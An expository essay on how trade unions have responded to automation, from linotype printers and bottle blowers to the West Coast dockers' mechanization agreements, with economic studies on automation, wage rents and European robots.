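Employers had argued for women operators before and continued to do so. According to the Grolier Club, a New York society of book collectors, the promoters of an 1840s typesetting machine recommended hiring women because their lower wages would offset its cost. *The Linotype* (1900), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, describes the employers' spokesman telling a conciliation board that anyone could learn the linotype because it was very like typewriting. He was arguing for the right to hire cheaper workers, so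 his opinion is weak evidence of how well they would have done the work.

The Old Treasury Building, a museum in Melbourne, reports that unions there reserved linotypes for men trained as compositors. In 1926 operators on the Melbourne *Herald* averaged £12 to £14 a week, about three times the basic wage for men. Their high pay could have come from the union keeping other people out, or from the value of a fast operator on an expensive machine. Union control did not save most of the jobs at two other Melbourne newspapers, which discharged more than two-thirds of their compositors.

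The clearest test would be to give trained printers and untrained people the same time on the same machine and compare their output and pay. Barnett gave no such figures. The next best evidence is how non-union offices behaved, but unions may have influenced that too. An owner might hire printers at good wages to discourage them from organising. Unemployed printers were also plentiful in the mid-1890s, so these offices could probably hire them cheaply.

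Another approach is to look at a strong union whose skill the new machine did not need, such as the bottle blowers' union when the Owens machine arrived. The blowers did not try to get hand workers' pay for running it. This supports Barnett, although the machine offered so few jobs that the blowers had little reason to fight for them. The printers' later fight over computer typesetting is a harder test. Computer typesetting replaced the last 61 linotypes at the *New York Times* in July 1978 (Library of Congress, 2022).

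Barnett has the better explanation of why American employers wanted printers, but the Toronto disputes show that he underestimated the union's influence over who counted as a printer and what terms employers had to offer. He did accept that some large newspapers may have given way because they feared a boycott by union supporters.

### Fewer newcomers and shared work

When a union admits fewer newcomers, it shifts the loss from new machines away from current members and onto people trying to enter the trade, as happened in English bootmaking. Barnett considered limiting admission the most effective tool a union could have for reducing displacement. Few American unions could use it, because local branches usually controlled the number of apprentices. The bottle blowers were an exception, with a national agreement that normally allowed one apprentice for every fifteen blowers.

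The blowers' employers did not want to give up the cheap labour of apprentices. In 1905 they offered to take none if the blowers accepted a 15 per cent pay cut. The union secured a complete stop to new apprentices only in 1909 and 1912, when it also accepted large pay cuts. In 1913 it raised apprentices' pay from half to three-quarters of the full rate and shortened their term from five years to four, which left employers little reason to take apprentices they did not need. Barnett thought the same change made earlier would have kept a thousand or more men out of a shrinking trade.

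During the depression of the mid-1890s, several local printers' unions limited each member to five days a week so that substitutes would have some work. This helped younger men who found regular jobs when business recovered. Barnett thought further support would have done less for older compositors who could not master the keyboard, because it would only have postponed their departure.

The bottle blowers planned to replace two shifts of eight and a half hours with three of seven, so that each factory would have employed 50 per cent more men. Employers objected that some furnaces could not run continuously and that they could not find enough boys to help. A few factories adopted the plan for a time. Starting in January 1909, the union also took 6 per cent of working members' earnings to help the unemployed, and it had raised $266,000 by August. Unemployed married men received $7 a week, about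 what a blower earned in a day before the machine was introduced.

### Why those who stay come first

Barnett concluded that unions were much better at protecting the pay of members who kept their jobs than at keeping everyone in the trade. One reason is that most members are still working at any given time, and the main threat to them from displaced colleagues is competition. If enough unemployed men offer to work for less, the union can no longer hold the rate for anybody. It therefore puts the rate first and helps displaced members when it can do so without endangering it.

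None of the unions organised retraining to move displaced hand workers into branches of the trade that machines had not reached. A few extra workers there would have done little harm, but a large number would have lowered pay in the only branches that were still secure.

About half of the stonecutters left the trade, yet their hourly pay rose by 26 per cent between 1895 and 1907, almost as much as the 27 per cent for granite cutters, whose trade was most like theirs. Bricklayers, who had the strongest union in the building trades, gained 42 per cent. The bottle blowers' pay fell much further behind. Their employers had invested heavily in hand factories that would lose most of their value unless the blowers' rates fell, and each extension of the Owens machine put another group of blowers out of work. Stone contractors had less money tied up in equipment, and the other building unions helped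 the stonecutters to enforce their rates.

Putting the wage rate first was hard on workers who had to leave the trade, but protecting everyone's place in it could be worse. British handloom weavers had no union strong enough to maintain a wage rate, and their pay collapsed while their numbers grew.

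## Trading consent to automation for job guarantees

The unions that Barnett studied put their current members first but could not promise any of them a job. From the 1950s, several stronger unions won that promise by accepting automation. In return, people already in the trade received job guarantees, early retirement money or a share of the savings. Under a job guarantee, an employer may not lay off named workers because of new technology. The workforce still shrinks by attrition, because the employer does not replace people who retire or leave.

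### Why some unions accept machines

Not every union wants such a bargain. Parker (2022) argues in *Adapt or Resist?* that the range of occupations in a union largely determines whether it fights a new machine. Suppose a newspaper employs 100 people and a machine can replace its 30 typesetters. In a typesetters' craft union, all 30 members face the same threat, while any benefit from lower costs goes to reporters, drivers and press operators in other unions. If one industrial union represents all 100 people, 70 of them keep their jobs and may earn more from a more profitable employer. They would also lose wages in any strike to protect the other 30.

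Parker assumes that union leaders want to stay in office and therefore follow the typical member. In the mixed union, fighting automation is riskier for leaders than accepting it. If they strike and lose, the typesetters leave, and the members who never wanted the strike decide the next union election. He therefore expects industrial unions to accept automation and seek help for the members it harms, and craft unions to oppose it.

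For the industrial unions, Parker used the archives of the AFL-CIO, the federation most American unions belonged to after 1955. Its president, George Meany, said in a 1956 pamphlet that "labor welcomes these technological changes". A congressional committee held nine days of hearings in October 1955, and no witness opposed automation, including those from the industrial unions. The unions asked for advance consultation, retraining, severance pay, early retirement and attrition in place of layoffs. Parker's example of a craft union is the New York local of the International Typographical Union, which resisted automation from 1948 to 1974.

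Parker's evidence is much better for the printers than for the industrial unions. Strikes and recorded votes show the printers' opposition, but the evidence that the AFL-CIO accepted automation is mainly pamphlets and testimony, which are easy to produce, and a federation does not negotiate over machines in individual plants. Parker found no direct evidence that industrial workers pressed their leaders to accept automation; he infers it from the leaders' behavior. He also acknowledges that industrial unions were larger and their members less skilled, so size or skill might explain the difference.

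A craft union's opposition can also be the first stage of a negotiation. Parker contrasts Rotterdam's dockers, who stopped the port for a day in January 2016, with the Las Vegas union of bartenders, cooks and housekeepers, which accepted retraining and advance notice of new technology without a strike. But the Rotterdam dockers also settled that July, letting the port's automation plans go ahead in exchange for job guarantees into 2020. The New York printers eventually made a similar deal after a much longer fight.

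### The New York printers

After the Second World War, two new processes threatened the printers who ran linotypes. In teletypesetting, a punched paper tape operated the linotype automatically. A newspaper could punch the tape itself or buy it from a news agency such as the Associated Press, in which case its own printers did not have to set the text. Phototypesetting did away with metal type, and computers later made the process much faster.

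The New York printers' local first fought for jurisdiction over new typesetting methods. Its 1948 contract let the newspapers use substitute processes only if the printers went on strike. By the early 1950s about 3,000 teletypesetting units were running elsewhere in the country, but New York's daily newspapers had none. The publishers recognised the union's jurisdiction over the new machines in 1955, and the union then set terms that made them uneconomic. Under a 1961 agreement, a newspaper had to train twice as many operators as it needed. Each course lasted 70 weeks at full pay and cost a further $2,000. By 1962 only newspapers that printed editions outside New York found teletypesetting worth using.

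The publishers still wanted to buy tape for stock market tables. In December 1962 the printers went on strike, partly over this, and the city had no daily newspapers for 114 days. The settlement let the publishers use tape for about two-thirds of the material they had hoped to set with it, and they agreed in principle to pay into an automation fund. In 1965 the union won a veto over any automated equipment in its members' work. The newspapers also had to pay the fund all their direct savings from outside tape, which left them little reason to use it.

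The union enforced its position by holding "chapel meetings" in the composing room during working hours. In April 1967 these took up 15 hours of every working day at the *Daily News*. The *Long Island Star-Journal* warned that it would go out of business unless it could cut costs by automating. The union refused and went on strike in March 1968, and the newspaper closed permanently.

By 1974 the *Daily News* had some phototypesetting machines that people outside the printers' union could run. When the printers slowed production that spring, the newspaper used the machines to set its pages, and the printers walked out. The other newspaper unions ignored their picket line, and the *News* kept publishing. The printers settled after 16 days.

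These events test Barnett's argument about union strength more severely than the linotype did. The same union won the linotype jobs in the 1890s, but that machine required a printer's knowledge, which phototypesetting evidently did not, at least for getting a newspaper out. The union was one of the strongest craft unions in the country, and it delayed phototypesetting for years, but it could not keep the work once the *News* could publish without printers. Barnett was right that a union cannot permanently hold work that no longer needs its members' skill. But the settlement shows how much a strong union could get in return for giving up that work.

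The 1974 contract let the publishers automate their composing rooms freely. It guaranteed a job for life to every regular printer and substitute who wanted to stay, even if the two sides never signed another contract. Those who left early received up to $15,000, and pensions improved. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41. They had been far less willing to accept earlier contracts that allowed much less automation. The 1961 agreement passed by 3,798 to 3,548, and in 1963 members rejected the strike settlement before accepting it in a second ballot.

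Parker concludes that the printers had been resisting unemployment and dropped their opposition once they no longer had to fear it. The votes also reflect the printers' alternatives. In 1974 they had just lost a strike, so many would probably have accepted less. But the 1961 bargaining committee had already complained that the publishers' offer did not compensate members enough for the coming machines, which suggests that compensation had long been part of the dispute.

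The guarantee covered only printers who already worked for the newspapers, and the publishers had no reason to hire more. Membership fell as these printers retired. The national union disbanded in 1986, and its remaining locals joined the Communications Workers of America. Computers were replacing printers in other cities too, so the New York contract was only one cause of the national union's decline.

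### The West Coast dockers

Dockers on the American West Coast traded their consent much earlier. They had won their bargaining power in a long strike in 1934, which ended the employers' control of hiring. Union hiring halls then shared out work among "registered" dockers. Over the next few years, members stopped work hundreds of times over particular grievances and so established local rules on how much cargo a load could contain and how many men a job required. These rules soon left some men with nothing to do. According to a history of the dispute published by IBEW 1245, a Californian electrical workers' local, idle dockers had the job title "witnesses".

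The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union also knew how much labor machines could replace. Unloading 10,000 tons of sugar took 6,650 hours of work when it came in sacks, but 1,000 when it was shipped loose. In 1957 the union's president, Harry Bridges, asked delegates whether they wanted to continue their "guerrilla resistance" or sell their work rules for specific benefits. He thought employers would not keep paying for muscle that machines could replace, and he wanted members to have a "share of the machine".

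The two sides signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in October 1960. Its text, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), let employers introduce labour-saving devices and change working methods, and ruled out any requirement to hire "unnecessary men". The old 2,100-pound limit on sling loads now applied only where dockers still built and moved loads by hand as before. Cargo that arrived on a pallet could go straight to the ship. Previously, dockers had unloaded it onto the pier and stacked it on another pallet. The basic number of men in the hold fell from eight, of whom four worked while four rested, to four, with extra men for cargo that dockers had to lift by hand. The union could still bring grievances over safety and excessive workloads.

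In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. That was about $330 a year for each of some 16,000 registered dockers, or less than three weeks' basic pay. The employers were paying for uninterrupted work as well as new rules, so they could reduce their payments by up to $13,650, about one day's share, for each day of an illegal stoppage.

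According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), at least $11 million of the fund was for a wage guarantee. If new methods reduced dockers' work in a port to an average of less than 35 hours a week, the fund made up the difference, but it paid nothing if hours fell because trade did. A docker with 25 years' service received $7,920 at 65, or could retire at 62 and draw the same sum at $220 a month for three years. The agreement also prohibited layoffs caused by automation.

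All this applied to "present fully registered" dockers and clerks, "minus attrition". The fund gave nothing to the casual workers who filled in on busy days, to probationary dockers waiting for full registration, or to anyone who might have become a docker later. "Minus attrition" meant that no one would inherit a retired docker's protection.

### What containers did to the docks

In the first few years, employers mostly used their freedom to have workers move bigger loads by hand. The union then demanded more machinery, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) takes this episode from Marc Levinson's *The Box*, a history of the container.

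Dockers were meanwhile getting more work. The table uses the employers' figures, as reproduced in Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979). They cover general cargo plus a fifth of dry bulk cargo, such as grain.

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (million tons) | 19.9 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked (millions) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
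| Tons per hour (1960 = 100) | 100 | 140 | 240 | 561 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

The first agreement was easy to keep because trade grew, and the ports needed more hours of work in 1966 than in 1960. When the two sides renewed the agreement in 1966, they dropped the wage guarantee and put more money into retirement. A docker with 25 years' service could now collect $13,000 on leaving at 62 or later. The payment fell by $83.33 for each month he stayed after qualifying, up to a total reduction of $3,000.

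Then containers arrived in large numbers. A container is a standard steel box that a factory or warehouse can fill and a crane can move from ship to truck in one lift. West Coast ports handled under half a million tons of containerised cargo in 1960 and 8.7 million in 1970. Between 1966 and 1977, total cargo rose by 81 per cent, but hours worked fell by 55 per cent.

The registered workforce shrank more slowly than the work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), the union had 16,428 dockers, clerks and foremen on the coast in 1958 and 11,401 in 1975, a decline of about 2 per cent a year, which retirement alone could account for. Joint limits on hiring kept newcomers out while the older men left. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote in 1979 that the employers had laid off no one. He had taken part in the negotiations and was hardly neutral,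 but the numbers are consistent with his claim.

The dockers who stayed did well. By Fairley's figures, the average fully registered docker earned $8,626 in 1970 and $16,410 in 1977, while working slightly fewer hours than in the 1960s. Prices rose by a little over half in those years, so average real earnings grew by about a fifth.

The employers did much better than the dockers. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a page from a San Francisco local history project, estimates that the shipping industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, roughly seven times the $29 million fund. The employers' own figures suggest savings nearer $160 million over 1961–66, compared with what the same cargo would have cost at 1960 productivity. Keesling used that method for the whole period to 1977 and got $4.1 billion. Both of these figures overstate the gain, as Barnett's figure of 36,000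 compositors did, because shippers would have sent less cargo at the old cost. Even so, the dockers sold their work rules cheaply, before anyone knew how much containers would save.

In 1971 Pacific Coast dockers tried to recover some of what they had lost, with a strike that closed the ports for 134 days. The main issue was who should fill and empty containers, because warehouse workers in the Teamsters union were doing work inland that dockers had once done on the pier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers* (1974) describes the 1972 settlement, which guaranteed fully registered dockers 36 hours' pay a week and probationary dockers 18. Employers also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that anyone else packed within 50 miles of a port, but a federal judge ruled it illegal that May. In 1973 the employers promised to reduce the registered workforce only through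 attrition.

Dockers on the East and Gulf coasts at first resisted outright. In 1962 the New York employers wanted smaller gangs, but the International Longshoremen's Association, a separate union, insisted on keeping gangs of 20. *Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, published by the National Academy of Arbitrators, describes how the dispute closed ports on both coasts. Between 1960 and 1970 the number of East and Gulf Coast dockers fell by 35 per cent, from 27,998 to 18,197, compared with 10 per cent on the West Coast. Trade with Asia was growing quickly and favoured western ports, which casts doubt on Air Freight News's claim that the difference resulted from resistance. The eastern union also changed its approach in the mid-1960s, accepting smaller gangs in New York in exchange for a guaranteed annual income.

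### The docks since 2000

West Coast dockers have repeated the trade. Their 2002 contract let employers use new information technology, and the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck* reported that some observers compared it with the 1960 agreement. A union spokesman told the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* that clerks would be paid until retirement even if there was no work for them. The contract also moved planning work into the union's jurisdiction, and about 100 non-union planners lost their jobs as a result. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* says that members have had the right to automate terminals since 2008. In return, the dockers received higher pay and pensions, workforce guarantees, minimum crews at automated terminals and the job of maintaining the new machines.

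The International Longshoremen's Association went on strike on the East and Gulf coasts on 1 October 2024, demanding much higher pay and a ban on automation, including semi-automated equipment. The dockers returned to work after three days, when the employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years. The two sides left automation for later talks and reached a full agreement in January 2025. The contract bans only fully automated cranes (Rojas, 2026, *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*).

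The strike mainly won the dockers more money rather than new protection from automation, because the previous contract had already ruled out fully automated terminals. A semi-automated crane needs a person for only part of each move, so one operator can run several. A ban on unstaffed cranes therefore still allows large job losses in the long run, though current dockers may retire before these happen. The new contract runs until September 2030.

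### What makes the bargain possible

A union can trade its consent for job guarantees only if the employer needs that consent. Dockers and newspaper printers both controlled a bottleneck, a point that all of the product has to pass through. Delays there do immediate damage, because a newspaper can't be sold a day late and a ship that cannot unload costs its owner money every hour. A very small group may be enough to control a bottleneck. In November 2026 about 250 watchmen who control the gates at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a new contract. They make up about 2 per cent of the workers there, but according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) the employers expected a watchmen's strike to disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo.

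Automation can end an employer's need for a union's members, so the timing of a deal matters. The West Coast dockers made theirs while employers still needed thousands of them to work the ships. The New York printers waited until the *News* had shown that it could publish without them. They still got lifetime jobs, probably because the publishers would save a lot of money and wanted to convert their composing rooms without further stoppages.

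The savings from automation have to cover the wages of workers the employer no longer needs. How long the employer pays those wages depends on how soon enough people retire. Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $50,000 a year, and a machine reduces the number it needs to 40. If their ages are spread evenly over forty-year careers, 2.5 retire each year, and the firm needs 24 years to shed the other 60. Over that time it pays for about 720 years of unneeded work, which costs $36 million. If their ages are spread evenly between 50 and 65, almost seven retire each year, and the surplus disappears in nine years and costs about $13.5 million.

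Early retirement reduces the cost further. A firm that pays a surplus 60-year-old worker a $100,000 bonus to leave saves $250,000 in wages up to age 65. This explains why the 1960 and 1974 agreements spent so much on retirement, and why the West Coast fund favoured dockers with 25 years' service, who had started by about 1935. A young workforce would have been much more expensive to buy out.

### What the bargain costs

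The people who lose most from a job guarantee have no vote on it. They include casual workers, everyone who would have entered the trade later, and workers in other unions or none, such as the planners of 2002. English bootmaking also lost its newcomers first, but that was because young people stayed away as the work declined, whereas on the docks the union and the employers jointly decided how many to admit.

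A guarantee can also fail the people it covers, because one newspaper's promise of a lifetime job offers little protection if the newspaper closes. The West Coast dockers reduced this risk by bargaining with all the employers together. Their fund and weekly pay guarantee came from the whole industry, so they did not depend on the survival of any one shipping company.

Attrition weakens the union as well. Each retirement removes a member who paid dues and could strike, and the AFL-CIO's unions accepted this loss when they asked for attrition instead of layoffs. How far a union declines depends largely on whether the automated workplace still needs its members. Automation left the printers' union with no work in newspaper composing rooms. Container terminals still need people to operate and repair the cranes, and the West Coast dockers' union has kept those jobs for its members. Its longest-serving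 members will be able to retire in 2028 on pensions of $113,000 a year.

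## Union wages as a reason to automate

The West Coast dockers' high pay also gives their employers a reason to buy more machines. A union can price its members out of work this way, much as the weavers' high earnings around 1800 helped make the power loom profitable. But a machine may also replace well-paid workers because it is cheaper than even low-paid labour, and the two cases have very different consequences for everyone else.

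### A machine that pays only because of the wage

Suppose union members earn $26 an hour and could earn $20 in their next best jobs. A new machine can do an hour of their work for $23, including its purchase price, power and repairs. The employer saves $3 an hour by installing it, but each worker moves to a $20 job and loses the whole rent of $6 an hour. Together, the employer and the worker are $3 an hour worse off.

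This $3 is a real loss of output. If pay reflects what people produce, the worker can produce $20 worth of something else in an hour, but the employer has used up $23 worth of steel, electricity and engineers' time to free that hour. No employer would have bought the machine to replace a worker who cost $20.

If the machine instead costs $15 an hour, the employer saves $11 and the worker still loses $6. The switch uses $15 to free labour worth $20, so total output rises by $5. The employer could fully compensate the worker and still gain $5, but is not required to.

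The union wage therefore changes the decision only if the machine costs between $20 and $26. A more expensive machine would lose money, and a cheaper one would replace the workers even if they had no union.

Within that range, both sides could do better by agreeing on a pay cut. At $22 an hour, the workers would earn $2 more than in their next best jobs, and the employer would pay $1 less than the machine would cost. But unions have good reason to be wary of such offers, because an employer gains by exaggerating how cheap the machine is, and a lower rate at one firm puts pressure on the rate at every other firm. The unions Barnett studied usually gave priority to protecting the rate.

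### How much pay American workers lost

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) estimated how much American workers lost between 1980 and 2016 when firms automated tasks that paid rents, meaning wages above what the same workers could earn elsewhere. In their model, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. Even if inventors produce machines for tasks with and without rents in equal proportions, firms install more of them in the tasks with rents, because they save more there. Workers who lose those tasks end up in jobs with smaller rents or none.

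Unions are only one source of these rents. Licensing rules also create them, as do firms that pay above the going rate to make people stay and work hard. The estimates therefore show what automation did to well-paid jobs in general, not how much of the damage unions caused.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 500 groups of workers, defined by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. To estimate how many tasks each group had lost to automation, they measured how much of the fall in workers' share of income in each of 49 industries was associated with the spread of robots, specialised machinery and specialised software. They assigned that loss to the groups that had done each industry's routine jobs in 1980. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay range had lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees had lost very few.

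A group that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another saw its average hourly pay fall by about 19 per cent relative to the other. To find out how much of this was lost rent, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at pay within each group. They reasoned that people near the bottom of a group's pay range had no rent to lose, so their pay fell only because demand for the group's labour weakened. At the 30th percentile, where 30 per cent of the group earn less, pay fell by 15.3 per cent. They attributed the other 3.7 points, about a fifth of the total, to lost rents. Pay fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, among people with unusually good jobs for their age and education.

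A rent loss of 3.7 per cent for every 10 per cent of tasks implies that the automated jobs had paid about 37 per cent above the going rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this by measuring rents directly and testing whether the groups most exposed to automation had moved out of high-rent jobs. Their signs of a high-rent job were that it pays more than other jobs do for similar people, that workers who lose it take large pay cuts, and that few people quit. These measures gave figures between 19 and 45 per cent, from which Acemoglu and Restrepo chose 35.

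High pay can also compensate for danger or discomfort, and that part of it is not a rent. If the union members' extra $6 an hour only made up for breathing fumes, they would be no worse off in a clean job at $20, and replacing them with a $23 machine would not be wasteful. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey to allow for working conditions, their estimate from pay within groups fell from 37 to 28 per cent. One old survey cannot cover everything unpleasant about a job, but the small drop suggests that most of the extra pay was rent.

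They calculated that, across the whole economy, automation explains 52 per cent of the growth in pay inequality between the groups since 1980, and that lost rents account for 10 of those 52 points. Automation lowered the real pay of men without a college degree by 8 per cent, but would have lowered it by only 2.4 per cent without the loss of rents.

Acemoglu and Restrepo claim that lost rents cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation. The example above helps show why. With a 35 per cent rent, a job pays $27 when the worker's next best option pays $20. They assume that machines cut the cost of a task by 30 per cent, so the machine costs about $18.90. The employer saves $8.10 and the worker loses $7, so the lost rent cancels about 86 per cent of the saving and leaves a net gain of $1.10. With a rent of 20 per cent, it would cancel a little over half.

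The 30 per cent saving comes from research on factory robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to every kind of automation because they had no detailed figures for the others. If machines saved 40 per cent instead, the same loss of rent would cancel about 65 per cent of the gain, and if they saved 25 per cent, automation would have made the country slightly poorer. The estimate that rents account for a fifth of the fall in pay depends much less on this assumption, so it is the more reliable of the two results.

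Other evidence supports the idea that high pay encourages automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industries with higher rents automated more, and they cite work by Hémous and colleagues (2025) finding that firms automated more after labour-market reforms raised wages. They also found weak evidence that the loss of rents was greater in the earlier years of the period they studied, as would be expected if firms automated the jobs with the highest rents first.

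### Pay that falls without a machine

Employers' ability to automate can lower pay even if they never install a machine. Economists call this the threat effect. A union that knows the machine costs $23 an hour may accept that rate, or a little less, to keep its members in work. The table compares this outcome with the one where pay cannot change.

| Machine's cost per hour | If pay stays at $26 | If the union can accept less |
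|---|---|---|
| $28 | Workers stay, at $26 | Workers stay, at $26 |
| $23 | Machine replaces them. Employer gains $3, worker loses $6, output falls by $3 | Workers stay, at about $23. Employer gains $3, worker loses $3, output does not change |
| $15 | Machine replaces them. Employer gains $11, worker loses $6, output rises by $5 | The same, because nobody would work for $15 when another job pays $20 |

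If an employer gets union workers to accept lower wages by threatening to automate, this is less wasteful than installing the machine, but it moves money from workers to the employer. The threat stops working once the machine costs less than the wages the workers could earn elsewhere.

American bottle manufacturers openly threatened to automate in 1909, but such threats seldom leave a record, and when they succeed there is no new machine to count, so most modern work on them has been theoretical. Antoine Arnoud and, separately, Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu have modelled how the option to automate weakens workers in pay negotiations. Their models show that the effect is plausible, but not how often it determines pay.

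Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024), in *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, studied the kinds of contract that workers accepted in 13 EU countries between 2006 and 2018. They divided each country's workers into 30 groups by age, sex and education, and measured the share of each group who had a fixed-term contract but wanted a permanent one, had a part-time job but wanted a full-time one, or wanted more hours. This share averaged about 11 per cent in 2006 and grew by 2 percentage points.

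The share of workers in insecure jobs grew more in groups whose work was more exposed to robots, mainly because more people had temporary contracts they did not want. Software and databases had no clear effect. Lewandowski and Szymczak think workers who could be replaced by a robot have little choice but to accept worse terms. They also suggest that because a firm can adjust its staff more easily than its machines, one with many robots may want workers it can let go when orders fall. Their data cannot separate the two explanations. Automation accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences between countries in the growth of insecure work.

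Acemoglu and Restrepo's results suggest that threats to automate were not the main way American workers lost their rents. Their estimate from pay within groups includes workers who kept a good job but earned less in it, while their direct measures of rents count only workers who moved out of good jobs. If threats had cut pay heavily in the jobs that survived, the estimate from pay should be much larger, but the two are about the same size. A modest effect could still fall within the margins of error, and neither method would detect threats that lowered pay across a whole group.

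### American and German robots

Factory robots are a good test of what unions can do because firms in many countries use similar machines but have very different unions. In the United States, each robot introduced between 1993 and 2007 eliminated about 3.3 jobs, according to *This was the year automation started taking over the workforce* (Dizikes, 2020). Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots also reduced factory employment in Germany, but that new service jobs made up for the loss.

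*Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) suggests that Germany's stronger unions help explain the difference. It cites a finding by Dauth and colleagues that German factory workers exposed to robots were twice as likely to stay with their original employer in regions with stronger unions. This comparison within Germany is better evidence than the contrast between the two countries, which also differ in their training systems, exports and the size of their car industries. It is still not conclusive, since the regions with strong unions may also have had larger and more secure firms.

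The contrast between America and Europe is also not sharp. Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018) applied the method that Acemoglu and Restrepo had developed for America to six countries that make up 85.5 per cent of the EU's market for industrial robots. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. If two-thirds of working-age adults have jobs, there are 1,500 adults for every thousand workers, so each robot eliminated 2.4 to 3 jobs, which is not far below the American figure.

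Other European studies are more positive. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) found that in 16 countries from 2000 to 2017, robots slightly reduced the chance that people left or lost their jobs, and slightly raised the chance that unemployed people found one. But *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe* (2023), by Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues, found that in 14 countries between 2006 and 2018, robots lowered the relative pay and employment of the groups most exposed to them, much as in America. The effect on household income inequality was minor.

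These results conflict less than they seem to, because some are about the total number of jobs and others are about how particular workers fare. A country can gain as many jobs as it loses while the people who used to do the automated work fall behind. If unions make a difference, they therefore probably affect who bears the loss.

### Who gains from a strong union

Haapanala and colleagues tested this with data from 1998 to 2019 for 27 European countries and the United States. They used labour force surveys to divide each country's workers into 18 groups by sex, age and education. They then examined how each group's chances of working in industry, or of being unemployed, changed as the number of robots per thousand workers rose, and whether those changes depended on the country's average union density.

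Where unions were strong, the share of young and low-educated workers in industry fell as robots spread. The share of workers over 35 hardly changed, and the share of university graduates rose. Where robots were spreading fastest, workers under 35 were almost twice as likely to work in industry where unions were weak than where they were strong. Haapanala and colleagues conclude that strong unions largely keep their current members in work until retirement, but that this hurts people who would have joined the industry later.

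Low-educated workers' share in industry fell from about 21 per cent in strongly unionised countries and rose from about 16 per cent in weakly unionised ones, ending at 18 or 19 per cent in both. Their unemployment rate stayed flat where unions were strong. Where unions were weak, it fell as robots spread, but from such a high level that its lowest point was about the same as the highest in the strongly unionised countries. Strong unions therefore went together with lower unemployment among the low-educated, but this advantage shrank as robots spread.

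These are correlations, and they don't prove that robots or unions caused the differences. In the same data, one more robot per thousand workers is associated with a fall of 2.26 percentage points in the unemployment rate, or about 23 fewer unemployed people for each robot. Robots are unlikely to have caused a fall that large. Firms probably buy more robots when and where industry is doing well, and countries with strong unions also differ from others in many other ways.

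Lewandowski and Szymczak have clearer evidence that unions soften the harm, because they could compare groups of workers within the same country. They estimate that robots increased unwanted temporary and part-time work most in groups with few union members, and that the effect disappeared where about a fifth of workers belonged to a union. Laws that make it harder to dismiss people did not offer this protection. This suggests that workers benefited from having someone to negotiate for them when employers brought in robots, and that legal protection alone was not a substitute.

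Both studies mainly measure union strength by membership, which understates it in countries such as France, where collective agreements cover many more workers than belong to unions. Lewandowski and Szymczak cite research by Leibrecht and colleagues (2023) that links collective bargaining to a smaller effect of robots on unemployment. *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026) uses both coverage and membership rates to examine how unions influence the effects of robots, with data on 24.5 million workers in 15 European countries between 2006 and 2018. Coverage is probably the better measure for pay, but membership may matter more within a workplace, where members have to enforce the agreement.

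Young people shut out of industry do not necessarily end up unemployed. Haapanala and colleagues found no sign that strong unions made robots especially harmful to young people's chances of finding any job. Dauth and colleagues found that young Germans responded by staying in education longer, and argued, according to Haapanala and colleagues, that society may gain from this overall. That is little help to someone who would have done well in a factory apprenticeship but not at university.

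### Bargaining over pay, or over pay and jobs

A strong union could lead employers to adopt robots sooner by raising pay and still get its members better treatment once the robots arrived. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work concerns which jobs employers automate, and the European research concerns what happens to workers as robots spread, so both sets of findings can be true.

Whether unions make automation wasteful depends on what they bargain over. In the $23 example, the waste arises because pay is fixed and the employer alone decides how many people to employ. Acemoglu and Restrepo note an exception, called efficient bargaining, in which the union and employer settle pay and the number of jobs together. The two sides would then agree on something like $22 an hour, and the employer would not buy the machine. The West Coast dockers' agreement of 1960 also covered both money and jobs, though it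 allowed employers to bring in machines.

Two European studies suggest that the way countries organise bargaining matters for automation. *The robots strike back* uses data for 14 countries between 1992 and 2017 and finds no conclusive evidence that strikes lead directly to more robots. Strikes and automation went together, however, in countries with liberal industrial relations, where unions and employers have fewer formal ways to settle issues jointly. Burdin reports that workplaces with employee representatives use more robots, mainly where pay-setting is relatively centralised. Representatives have less influence over wages there, so employers are unlikely to be adopting robots to escape their pay demands. Representatives may instead make robots easier to introduce by helping to organise training, working hours and the redesign of jobs. Burdin treats this as exploratory, and it may partly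 reflect the kind of workplace that has representatives.

If a union agreement covers most employers in the region, the union member's next best job may pay $25 an hour instead of $20. A member replaced by the $23 machine then loses only $1 an hour, and the machine frees labour worth $25, so output rises by $2. This holds only if there are enough jobs at $25. If the high rate leaves some people without work, an hour of their labour is worth less than $25, and the machine may be wasteful.

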